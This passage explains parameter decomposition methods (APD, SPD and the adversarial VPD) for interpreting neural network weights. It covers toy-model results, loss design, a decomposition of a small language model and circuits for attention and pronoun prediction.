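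Training can also change the subcomponents themselves. If it moved the contribution of 0.1 from subcomponent 2 to subcomponent 1, the network would no longer need subcomponent 2 on this input, and the total loss would fall. Over many inputs, training therefore favours directions that let the network use few subcomponents at a time.

Random ablation makes mistakes easier to correct than they are in APD. If the importance of a useful subcomponent is wrongly 0, its mask is still above zero in almost every step, so it still receives gradients. APD trains only the selected components to reproduce the output, so a useful component left out of the selection gets no such correction.

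### Results on the same toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the trained toy models from the APD study and on some harder ones. In the superposition model with five features, they started with 20 subcomponents. Five of these came to match the columns of $W$, and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero.

They also made a version with an identity matrix in the middle, which passes the hidden layer on unchanged. This tests whether a decomposition splits one linear map into needless pieces. An identity matrix of rank two needs exactly two subcomponents, and both should be active on nearly every input. SPD found these two along with the five columns, while APD did not recover the correct mechanisms. The table compares the recovered columns with the originals:

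| Model | APD: cosine similarity | APD: relative length | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

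SPD has almost no shrinkage. APD penalises the singular values directly, so shrinking a component reduces its simplicity loss. The weight removed from that component must then appear in others, because the components must still sum to the original weights. SPD penalises only the importances, which control how much of a subcomponent the masks can remove, so shrinking a useful subcomponent does not reduce the penalty.

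In the compressed-computation model, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. The setup made this result easier to reach, because the 100 inputs have independent directions in a stream of 1,000 channels, so the matrix can read each one without interference. The run also started with only 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it couldn't have found more.

The two methods split the MLP's output matrix differently. APD divided it into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that tend to be active together whatever the input, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50 that writes all the neurons' results back to the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues were not sure in advance which answer was right. They believe that SPD's answer is more accurate and that APD's resulted from a poor choice of $k$, partly because SPD's subcomponents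 reproduce the original computation more cleanly.

SPD's result depends on a setting too. When $\beta_3$ was too high, SPD also divided the output matrix into roughly one piece per input, but importances far below their correct value of 1 and high reconstruction losses were signs of the problem. When $\beta_3$ was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix. Values in between gave the expected result, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe SPD as much less sensitive to $\beta_3$ than APD is to $k$.

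SPD also recovered the expected mechanisms when the neurons were divided between two layers, and in a new model with 102 inputs and 51 neurons in three layers. APD had worked poorly on models with more than two layers. However, SPD's results for the two-layer and three-layer models varied with the random starting point, and in the two-layer model the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain.

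### Using the method without a known answer

The settings are harder to choose for a real network because nobody knows its correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that the masked network performs almost as well as the original, and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. One could also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model to see whether SPD recovers it.

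Grouping the subcomponents is another unsolved problem. In the toy models, it was easy to see which ones belonged together, but a large network would need an algorithm to group them. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bushnaq and colleagues finished the work, lists this among the method's limitations, along with the amount of computation it needs and its remaining sensitivity to settings.

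The importance functions may be too simple for larger networks. Each one takes as input only how strongly its own subcomponent's direction is present, but whether the network needs a subcomponent can depend on activity elsewhere in the network. For example, an attention query has no effect if no key matches it. A function given only the query would still have to assign it a high importance, so the decomposition would seem to need more subcomponents than it does. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest letting the functions use information from the whole network. This shouldn't make it much easier for a wrong decomposition to get a low loss, because the functions only set the lower limits of the masks.

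Random masks can also miss a false decomposition. If it fails only when ten unneeded subcomponents all have masks below 0.1, each random draw has a one in ten billion chance of exposing the failure, so training would almost never detect it. The 2026 successor to SPD therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging masks.

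## Adversarial decomposition of a small language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues released adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the successor to SPD. The V comes from "adversarial", because APD already referred to the attribution-based method. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and masks. Its main addition is an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging masks. Earlier work had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model at once.

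### Removing unneeded pieces in any combination

Like its predecessors, VPD requires the model's output to stay the same no matter which unneeded subcomponents one removes, or how much of each. Removing all of them together is a much weaker test, because some of their effects may cancel out.

Suppose that on some input two subcomponents write +4 and −4 to the same output, and that both have a causal importance of 0. In the original model their contributions add up to 0. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the squared error is

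$$(4m_1 - 4m_2)^2 = 16\,(m_1 - m_2)^2$$

Removing both subcomponents gives an error of 0, so a test that only removes them together would count both as unneeded. If the masks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $(m_1 - m_2)^2$ averages 1/6, and the error averages about 2.67. The worst masks keep one subcomponent whole and remove the other, which gives an error of 16. VPD's requirement therefore makes both subcomponents causally important on this input, even though their combined effect is zero.

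Random masks are enough to expose this pair because an average draw already gives a large error, but they are much less effective when many small contributions cancel. Suppose 50 subcomponents each write +0.1 and another 50 each write −0.1. Under random masks, the squared error averages only about 0.08. An adversary that keeps all the positive subcomponents and removes all the negative ones produces an output of 5. The squared error is then 25, about 300 times the average, compared with six times for the pair.

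Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. When they trained a decomposition without the adversary, they could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing, even though the masks affected only subcomponents that were supposed to be unneeded.

The strict requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose 200 subcomponents explain the model's prediction on one text and a different 200 explain its prediction on another. If including the subcomponents a prediction doesn't need leaves that prediction unchanged, a model containing all 400 should still make both predictions.

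### Five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and their importances on a weighted sum of five losses. For the language model, the weights were

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

**The adversarial loss** is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model. Each subcomponent's mask is $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, as in SPD, where $g$ is its importance, but an adversary chooses $r$, which SPD draws at random. The adversary therefore can't change the mask of a subcomponent with an importance of 1.

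The adversary uses gradient ascent. It computes how the divergence would change if each $r$ moved slightly, moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the divergence, and clips any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Suppose the values for the cancelling pair start at 0.6 and 0.5, giving an error of 0.16. The gradients are +3.2 and −3.2, so a step size of 0.05 moves the values to 0.76 and 0.34, and the error rises to 2.8. The next step would take both values out of range, so the adversary clips them to 1 and 0, the worst case.

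A full search at every training step would be slow, so the adversary keeps its values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. Each of the 64 texts in a batch has its own value for every subcomponent at each of 512 positions, or about 1.3 billion values in all. Because the texts change while the values carry over, the adversary has to find masks that are harmful on many texts, which makes it harder to exploit the random noise in a single text.

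**The stochastic loss** measures the same divergence with random masks. It mainly keeps training from stalling early on, but it also stops training from sacrificing average performance to protect against rare worst cases. SPD used two reconstruction losses, one of which took a separate run for each matrix. VPD replaces both with a single loss, computed in one run that masks a random selection of matrices at each position.

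**The importance loss** penalises $g^p$, as in SPD, but here $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At the start, the penalty for an importance of 0.1 is only 1% of the penalty for an importance of 1, which makes the optimisation easier. By the end, the ratio is about 40%, so the loss is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use and pushes small importances towards zero more strongly.

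VPD replaces SPD's tiny MLPs with one much larger transformer that predicts the importances of all the subcomponents. Its input is the activations that enter every decomposed matrix, at all positions in the text, so its predictions can depend on activity elsewhere in the model. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

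**The frequency loss** deals with a gap in SPD's idea of simplicity. A rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated computations. Suppose one circuit reads the direction $V_A$, another reads $V_B$, and both write to the same direction $U$. Their sum is

$$U V_A^\top + U V_B^\top = U\,(V_A + V_B)^\top$$

which still has rank one. The importance loss doesn't favour separating them. If the model never needs both circuits at the same position, one combined subcomponent costs exactly as much as two separate ones, and if it sometimes does, the combined one is cheaper.

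Some of the subcomponents in actual decompositions did seem to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the reading direction and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way. To discourage this, VPD adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that the model uses often:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions in the batch, and $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ over those positions for subcomponent $c$. This sum is roughly the number of positions where the model needs $c$.

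Suppose a batch has 1,000 positions, and the model needs circuit A at 100 of them and circuit B at another 100. A subcomponent that combines both circuits has $s = 200$, and its term in the sum is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Two separate subcomponents have $s = 100$ each, and their terms add up to about 1,332, so splitting them lowers the loss. Splitting a single computation into two halves that the model needs at the same 200 positions would instead double the penalty.

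Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also give a theoretical reason for it. An error in a subcomponent's numbers does harm every time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents must be specified more precisely. Under some simplifying assumptions, the number of bits needed to specify a subcomponent grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. They are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

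**The remainder loss** keeps the decomposition close to the original weights. For each matrix $W^l$, VPD defines the remainder as whatever the subcomponents leave out:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top$$

The sum is exact by definition because it includes the remainder. But the remainder can have any rank, so it could contain important computations. VPD prevents this by fixing the remainder's importance at 0, which lets the random masks and the adversary remove it, and by penalising its average squared entry. That average was 0.0000024 by the end of training. The penalty has a weight of 10 million, so it still made up almost all of the total loss, but the results are not very sensitive to this weight.

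VPD also changes how SPD handles importances near zero. SPD let them fall slightly below zero, which could make the masks negative and the training unstable. VPD sets importances that would be negative to zero but keeps a small gradient for them. With this change, SPD mostly stops splitting a matrix into one piece per input when the importance loss is too strong, so the splitting came largely from an implementation detail.

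### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a standard transformer with 4 layers, 768 residual channels, 6 attention heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. More than half of its roughly 67 million parameters are token embeddings, which VPD did not decompose. The other 28 million or so are in 24 weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer. The decomposition took 400,000 training steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's own training.

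The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, had an importance above zero at each position.

| Layer | Subcomponents allowed | Alive | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
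| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, the model needs between eight and nine subcomponents per matrix at each position, or about 205 in all. A singular value decomposition would typically split each matrix into 768 rank-one pieces, or 18,432 in all, and almost all of them would be in use at every position. VPD's description of any one prediction is therefore far shorter, if the 205 subcomponents are enough to produce it.

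The number of alive subcomponents varies a lot across the four layers. Layer 1 has fewer than a quarter as many as layer 0, and its query matrix has only 15. The subcomponents that are not alive are still part of the sum that makes up the weights, but VPD estimates that the model almost never needs them.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The most direct check is to run the model with different masks and measure its cross-entropy loss on held-out text. All the masked runs in this table leave out the remainder.

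| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

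The last column shows how much of its total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above 0, the loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute because the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. The original model spent the last 18% of its training lowering its loss from 2.72 to 2.71. The measure is probably somewhat generous, because the learning rate was still close to its highest value at step 11,800. A model that trained for only 11,800 steps and lowered its learning rate towards the end would usually have a lower loss than the original had at that step.

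Few studies report this figure. The only other example Bushnaq and colleagues know of is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8–27% while masking a whole model, which looks favourable. But the two models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute about equally efficiently.

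Random masks, which keep about half of each subcomponent with zero importance on average, give a lower loss than removing those subcomponents completely. Together, the subcomponents must therefore contribute something useful, although each may contribute very little.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that training directly for the results in the last four rows can make the loss almost perfect, but they avoid this because it wouldn't show that the subcomponents capture the model's computation. Such training could produce subcomponents that give the right output only in that test.

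### Attacking the decomposition

The adversary provides a stricter check. For evaluation, it starts from scratch on each batch and has to use the same values for all 128 texts in it. It also gets many more steps than it had during training. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rises quickly with the length of the search:

| Steps of attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
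| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model, because it assigns almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. After 20 steps, the text it generates still makes some sense.

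The decomposition fails this test under the strict definition, since some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal and a long enough search finds them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary with enough freedom can exploit noise even in a decomposition they would consider correct. But they think much more robustness is achievable, and they call their current search method relatively primitive.

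In a control run with the same settings but no adversarial loss, the masked model had a clearly higher loss, especially when the masks removed most of the unneeded subcomponents. Training with random masks alone rarely covers this case.

### More capacity without more pieces

Feature splitting is a common problem in dictionaries of features. When a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has more features, it may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. A single feature for dates, for example, might become separate features for dates in news articles, in legal documents and in code. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have one feature for every training example. It would then be very sparse and accurate, but it would only have memorised the data.

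VPD's masks should prevent this. Suppose two subcomponents could describe a mechanism in a matrix, but a decomposition uses a hundred specialised ones instead, each suited to one kind of input and marked as needed only for that kind. Keeping only the needed one would reproduce the output. But random or adversarial masks would also turn on many of the others, which respond to the same input because they read similar directions. The output would have the wrong size and direction, and the loss would rise.

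To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition, which ranged from about 19,500 to 156,000. The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than the 9,972 in the main decomposition because here a subcomponent counted as alive only if it was active at least once per million tokens.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. In contrast, when they gave transcoders eight times as many features, the number of alive features grew almost in proportion.

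They also looked for splitting directly. For each unit in a small decomposition, they counted the units in a large one that wrote in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In single-layer transcoders, 57% of the units in the small dictionary had more than one match, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

The low rate of multiple matches doesn't necessarily mean that nothing has split, because VPD's subcomponents differ considerably even between runs of the same size, and many of them may have few matches of any kind. The constant number of alive subcomponents doesn't have this problem. It shows that VPD leaves extra capacity unused, as it also did in the toy models and in a smaller language model trained on SimpleStories, but it doesn't establish that 7,000 is the right number of pieces.

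### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. They trained per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. When trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, both kinds raised the loss more than VPD did at a given level of sparsity, under all three ways of counting active units. This test favours VPD, which is trained on the model's final predictions. When the transcoders were trained on the final predictions too, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. The better transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD under the same conditions. But the transcoders did well only under the conditions they had been trained in. Those trained on undistorted activations from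 the original model raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each instead received the errors of the transcoders before it. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setup, probably because its masks expose it to many kinds of distortion during training and because each masked run still uses the original model's architecture.

### Different runs find different pieces

If there is one correct way to divide a model into parts, repeated runs of a good method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times with different random seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, and they averaged these similarities. An average of 1 would mean the runs found the same directions.

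| Units compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on layer activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on layer activations | 0.61 |

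Before training, the similarity between VPD's written directions is about 0.13, so the runs do agree to some extent. VPD is slightly more consistent than transcoders trained on the same kind of objective, but much less consistent than transcoders with their usual training, especially the per-layer ones. The similarity for whole matrices is lower partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25.

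Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a neural network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as it may have many equally good solutions to the same problem. That could well be true, but the results are also consistent with most runs being wrong in different ways. Either way, anyone who labels a subcomponent from a single run should be cautious about calling it a part of the model, since another run might not contain a close match.

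### Grouping subcomponents

VPD comes with an algorithm for grouping subcomponents that belong to the same mechanism, a step that SPD left to the researcher. Like APD, the algorithm looks for a short description. If the subcomponents form $k$ groups, the cost of a grouping is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\bigl(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which the model needs at least one member of group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The two terms are again the bits needed to identify a group and to describe its contents.

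The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step, it ranks all pairs of groups by how much merging them would change the cost, then merges a pair chosen at random from the best few, because always taking the best pair could lead to a poor grouping overall. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point at which merging stopped lowering the cost.

The grouping depends on $\alpha$. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and two subcomponents are needed equally often. If each is needed in half of the cases where the other is, the algorithm should merge them when $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90%, the limit rises to about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis, because most subcomponents already seemed interpretable on their own.

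The algorithm compares importances only at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions, such as a query at one token that matches a key at an earlier one. Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the adversary stricter than necessary. During training, the adversary can remove one subcomponent and keep another, which may be an unfair test if both belong to the same mechanism.

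### Tuning and interpretability

VPD still takes a lot of tuning. The weight of the importance loss and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary usually need the most work. If the importance loss has too much weight, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly, and if it has too little, too many subcomponents are active at once. If the frequency loss is too weak, VPD tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings.

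Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that importances are mostly close to 0 or 1, although subcomponents affect the output to many different degrees. They suggest training a network to predict how much leaving out each subcomponent would reduce accuracy. A reader could then choose between a short, rough description of a prediction and a longer, more accurate one.

A more basic limit is that VPD minimises how much of the weights are needed for each prediction, which is only a proxy for how simple the computation is. A few rank-one matrices can still interact in complicated ways once their outputs pass through the MLP's neurons. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and the rank limit and frequency loss may both miss other kinds of complexity.

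Part of the evidence that the subcomponents are interpretable comes from an intruder test. A language model is given several passages in which a subcomponent is active and one in which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. This cutoff seems reasonable, since dropping importances that small hardly affects the model's loss.

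An outside test on larger models was less favourable. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and reported intruder scores of 37% for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. The last two are no better than chance, and ignoring small importances didn't help. Cao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they decomposed one matrix at a time instead of a whole model, so the scores may partly reflect how they set up VPD.

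## What decomposed weights reveal about attention, facts and grammar

An intruder test can show that a subcomponent is active in similar passages, but not what it does there. Researchers find that out by removing or altering the subcomponent and seeing how the model's attention or predictions change. They have done this for a few behaviours of small transformers.

### A copying circuit in a toy transformer

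Induction is a simple kind of copying. If a text mentions "Anna Berg" and later "Anna", a model can predict "Berg" by copying the word that followed the first "Anna". This takes two attention layers. The first layer records at the position of "Berg" that the previous word was "Anna". In the second, the later "Anna" attends to that position and copies "Berg".

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used SPD to look for these two steps in a toy model. They trained a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs on random sequences of 64 tokens. A special token appears twice in each sequence, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. Each weight matrix could have up to 100 subcomponents, but SPD used very few:

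| Matrix | Where the model mainly needs it | Subcomponents used |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 query | Token to copy | 1 |
| Layer 0 key | First special token | 1 |
| Layer 0 value | First special token | 1 |
| Layer 1 query | Final special token | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | Token to copy | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | Token to copy | 11, about 5 at a time |

These are the positions one would expect for induction. The last matrix uses more subcomponents because it has to indicate which of 128 tokens to copy, and a rank-one matrix can pass on only one number.

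The layer 0 key appears to match each token with the position after it. To test this, Christensen and Smith withheld the position information from the query at the token to copy. Its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The decomposed model's attention patterns match the original's closely in layer 1 (KL divergence of 0.002) but less closely in layer 0 (0.385). Christensen and Smith trained the decomposition only on the final prediction, so the mismatch may be at positions that don't affect the answer.

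They also added a small attention network to SPD's importance functions, so that a subcomponent's importance can depend on other positions. For example, in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more than the first for what follows "manager".

### Two sports facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of both correctly. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. That figure somewhat overstates the reduction, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the text.

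Three subcomponents in the first MLP layer looked specific to one athlete. Two were active on "obe" (the second part of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith went back to the original weights and removed the connection between the direction each one reads, $\hat v$, and the direction it writes, $\hat u$ (both scaled to length 1):

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - (\hat u^\top W \hat v)\,\hat u\,\hat v^\top$$

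The number in brackets is the strength of this connection in the original matrix. The edit sets it to zero and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

Removing the "Woods" connection made "golf" much less likely. The probability of "basketball" fell most when both the "obe" and "Bryant" connections were removed, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball. The edits had much less effect on 100 other factual sentences written by GPT-5. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit weakened the association in only one direction.

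Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. But the result would be the same if the three subcomponents only helped the model recognise the names and later layers supplied the sport. Both sentences are about which sport an athlete plays, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Testing the model on other facts about the same athletes would help.

Using so little data also makes it easier for training to build a new mechanism instead of finding the existing one, because most of GPT-2's weights do nothing useful on two sentences and can be repurposed. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly into the residual stream, which would make the earlier layers look unnecessary. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this. They discouraged it by replacing only a random selection of layers in some of the training runs,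 so that a new mechanism would have to work alongside the original weights.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a layer can spread one behaviour over several heads. VPD, which decomposes a whole language model, can capture such behaviour because each of its subcomponents belongs to a query or key matrix that covers all the heads in a layer.

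Let $x_t$ be the normalised residual stream at the current position and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier one. If the query matrix is a sum of subcomponents $U_c V_c^\top$, and the key matrix is a sum of subcomponents $U_d V_d^\top$, then the query and key are

$$q = \sum_c U_c\,(V_c^\top x_t), \qquad k = \sum_d U_d\,(V_d^\top x_s)$$

The model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the score also depends on the distance between them. With $R$ as the rotation for that distance, and leaving out a constant scale, multiplying out the two sums gives

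$$q^\top R\,k = \sum_{c,d} (V_c^\top x_t)\,(U_c^\top R\,U_d)\,(V_d^\top x_s)$$

Each term corresponds to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent's direction is present at the current position, and the last factor is how strongly the key subcomponent's direction is present at the earlier position. The middle factor depends only on the weights. It has a separate value for each head because each head uses its own section of the vectors $U_c$ and $U_d$.

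Suppose the first factor is 2 and the last is 3. If the middle factor is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and −0.1 for tokens 20 positions apart, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first case and subtracts 0.6 in the second. So the same two subcomponents can increase attention to recent tokens and reduce attention to distant ones.

Layer 1 has 15 alive query subcomponents and 48 alive key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs per head. Bushnaq and colleagues used the middle factor to find pairs that interact strongly, then used the full terms to see what those pairs contribute on actual text.

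### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1, which gives that token about 60% of its attention on average. Several other heads in layer 1 also attend quite strongly to the previous token.

One pair of subcomponents seems to account for this behaviour in all of these heads. The query subcomponent is causally important at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but also have substantial weights in other heads. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

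When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. This test doesn't isolate the pair's effect, because the query subcomponent also interacts with other keys. But subtracting only the pair's terms from the attention scores removed the attention to recent tokens too, which is good evidence that the pair is responsible.

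The heads may share this behaviour because together they can move more information than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions from which the heads read their values and found that these overlap little more than those of random matrices, and often less. They regard this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction is strongest at longer distances, and the range varies between heads. It may help the model keep track of open brackets or the format of a list, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not test what later layers do with the information.

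After publication, a commenter worried that VPD depends on each component being important on only a few tokens, since the circuits most relevant to safety might be active on almost all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the previous-token pair is active on nearly every token. They conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

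### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

Another query subcomponent in layer 1 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, and not after "she" or "they". Two key subcomponents provide the matching keys. One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The query subcomponent interacts with them mostly in head 3.

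The detector isn't very precise, since a linking verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence is also less direct than for the previous-token pair, because it comes from the weights, the attention terms and the learned importances, without a separate ablation of the pair.

### From "princess" to "her"

To follow a prediction through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph. The nodes are subcomponents at particular positions, and the edges estimate how strongly one influences another. If $h_c$ is the inner activation of subcomponent $c$ (how strongly the direction it reads is present) and $g_c$ is its causal importance, the edge from $c$ to a later subcomponent $d$ is

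$$\text{attribution}(c \to d) = \left(\frac{\partial h_d}{\partial h_c}\right)_{\text{direct}} h_c\; g_c$$

The derivative includes only the direct effect because gradients are blocked at all other subcomponents. For example, suppose raising $h_c$ by 1 raises $h_d$ by 0.5 directly and by another 0.6 through a third subcomponent. The derivative is then 0.5, not 1.1. If $h_c$ is 4 and $g_c$ is 1, the attribution is 2.

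The full graph for a short sentence has hundreds of nodes, because the model has to predict every token. To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues prune the graph. They keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importances for this one prompt, penalizing large importances. The model must still give the chosen token a high probability under both random and adversarial masks. The adversary can only change subcomponents that the original decomposition marked as needed on this prompt. Otherwise, with only one prompt to attack, it could exploit noise in the thousands of other subcomponents.

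One example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The pruned graph has 150 subcomponents, and the two strongest influences on "her" come from separate paths.

The first path carries information from "princess":

1. Two subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess". The second of them is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, such as scientific writing.
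2. A value subcomponent in layer 3 reads the result at the position of "princess".
3. Attention moves it to "lost". The key and query subcomponents involved are active almost everywhere, so this seems to be ordinary attention to the previous token.
4. An output subcomponent writes it to the residual stream, where it raises the probability of "her".

When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated this output subcomponent in the full model, the top prediction changed to "his".

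The second path starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP respond to verbs and feed subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP that make a pronoun more likely. One of the layer 2 subcomponents depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second.

The graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the first graph. Both graphs include the path from the verb, but the prince graph lacks the path that carries femaleness.

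These two paths are only a small part of either graph, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain the rest. An attribution also doesn't describe how subcomponents interact at an MLP's neurons. In a preliminary check of the layer 0 MLP, most pairs of subcomponents overlapped little, either because they used different neurons or were rarely active together, but a few subcomponents overlapped with many others. Layer 1 had particularly many overlaps.

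### What plain pruning leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned the "princess" graph without random or adversarial masks, using the importances themselves as masks. This left only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main ones in the two paths. The table shows the probability of "her" in each graph:

| Masks used in the test | Graph with 150 subcomponents | Graph with 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
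| Importances | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph does very well in the first two rows, and it still works when "lady" replaces "princess", at least with the importances as masks. With adversarial masks, the prediction disappears, because the six subcomponents can produce "her" but don't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Pruning with random masks didn't solve the problem. The resulting graph had 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005.

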